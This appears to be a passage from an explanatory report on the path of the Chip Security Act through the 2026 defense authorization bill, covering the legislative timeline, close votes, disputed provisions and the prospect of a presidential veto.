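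Once the text is public, each chamber must pass it in identical form and the president must sign it. The previous year's bill became law 11 days after the Banking Committee celebrated the inclusion of its provisions in the final version. At that pace, a text released as late as December 13, 2026, would become law on December 24.

The votes were closer in 2026. The House passed its version of the bill 216 to 212. That version included the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, which is unrelated to defense, and negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. In the Senate, opponents could require 60 votes, ten more than supporters had in July.

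Other provisions were also in dispute. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that Democrats were trying in mid-November to remove a measure on developing weapons technology with Israel. A senator who supported the Chip Security Act might still vote against the defense bill over another provision. Warren and Schumer, for example, had cosponsored the chip measure, but that did not commit them to the rest of the bill.

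Trump could also veto the defense bill, though he had not threatened to do so over the chip bills in any public statement reported by December 6. He would have to reject the whole defense bill to stop them. Congress last enacted a defense authorization over a veto for fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. An override requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and Congress would have to complete it before the session ends on January 3, 2027.
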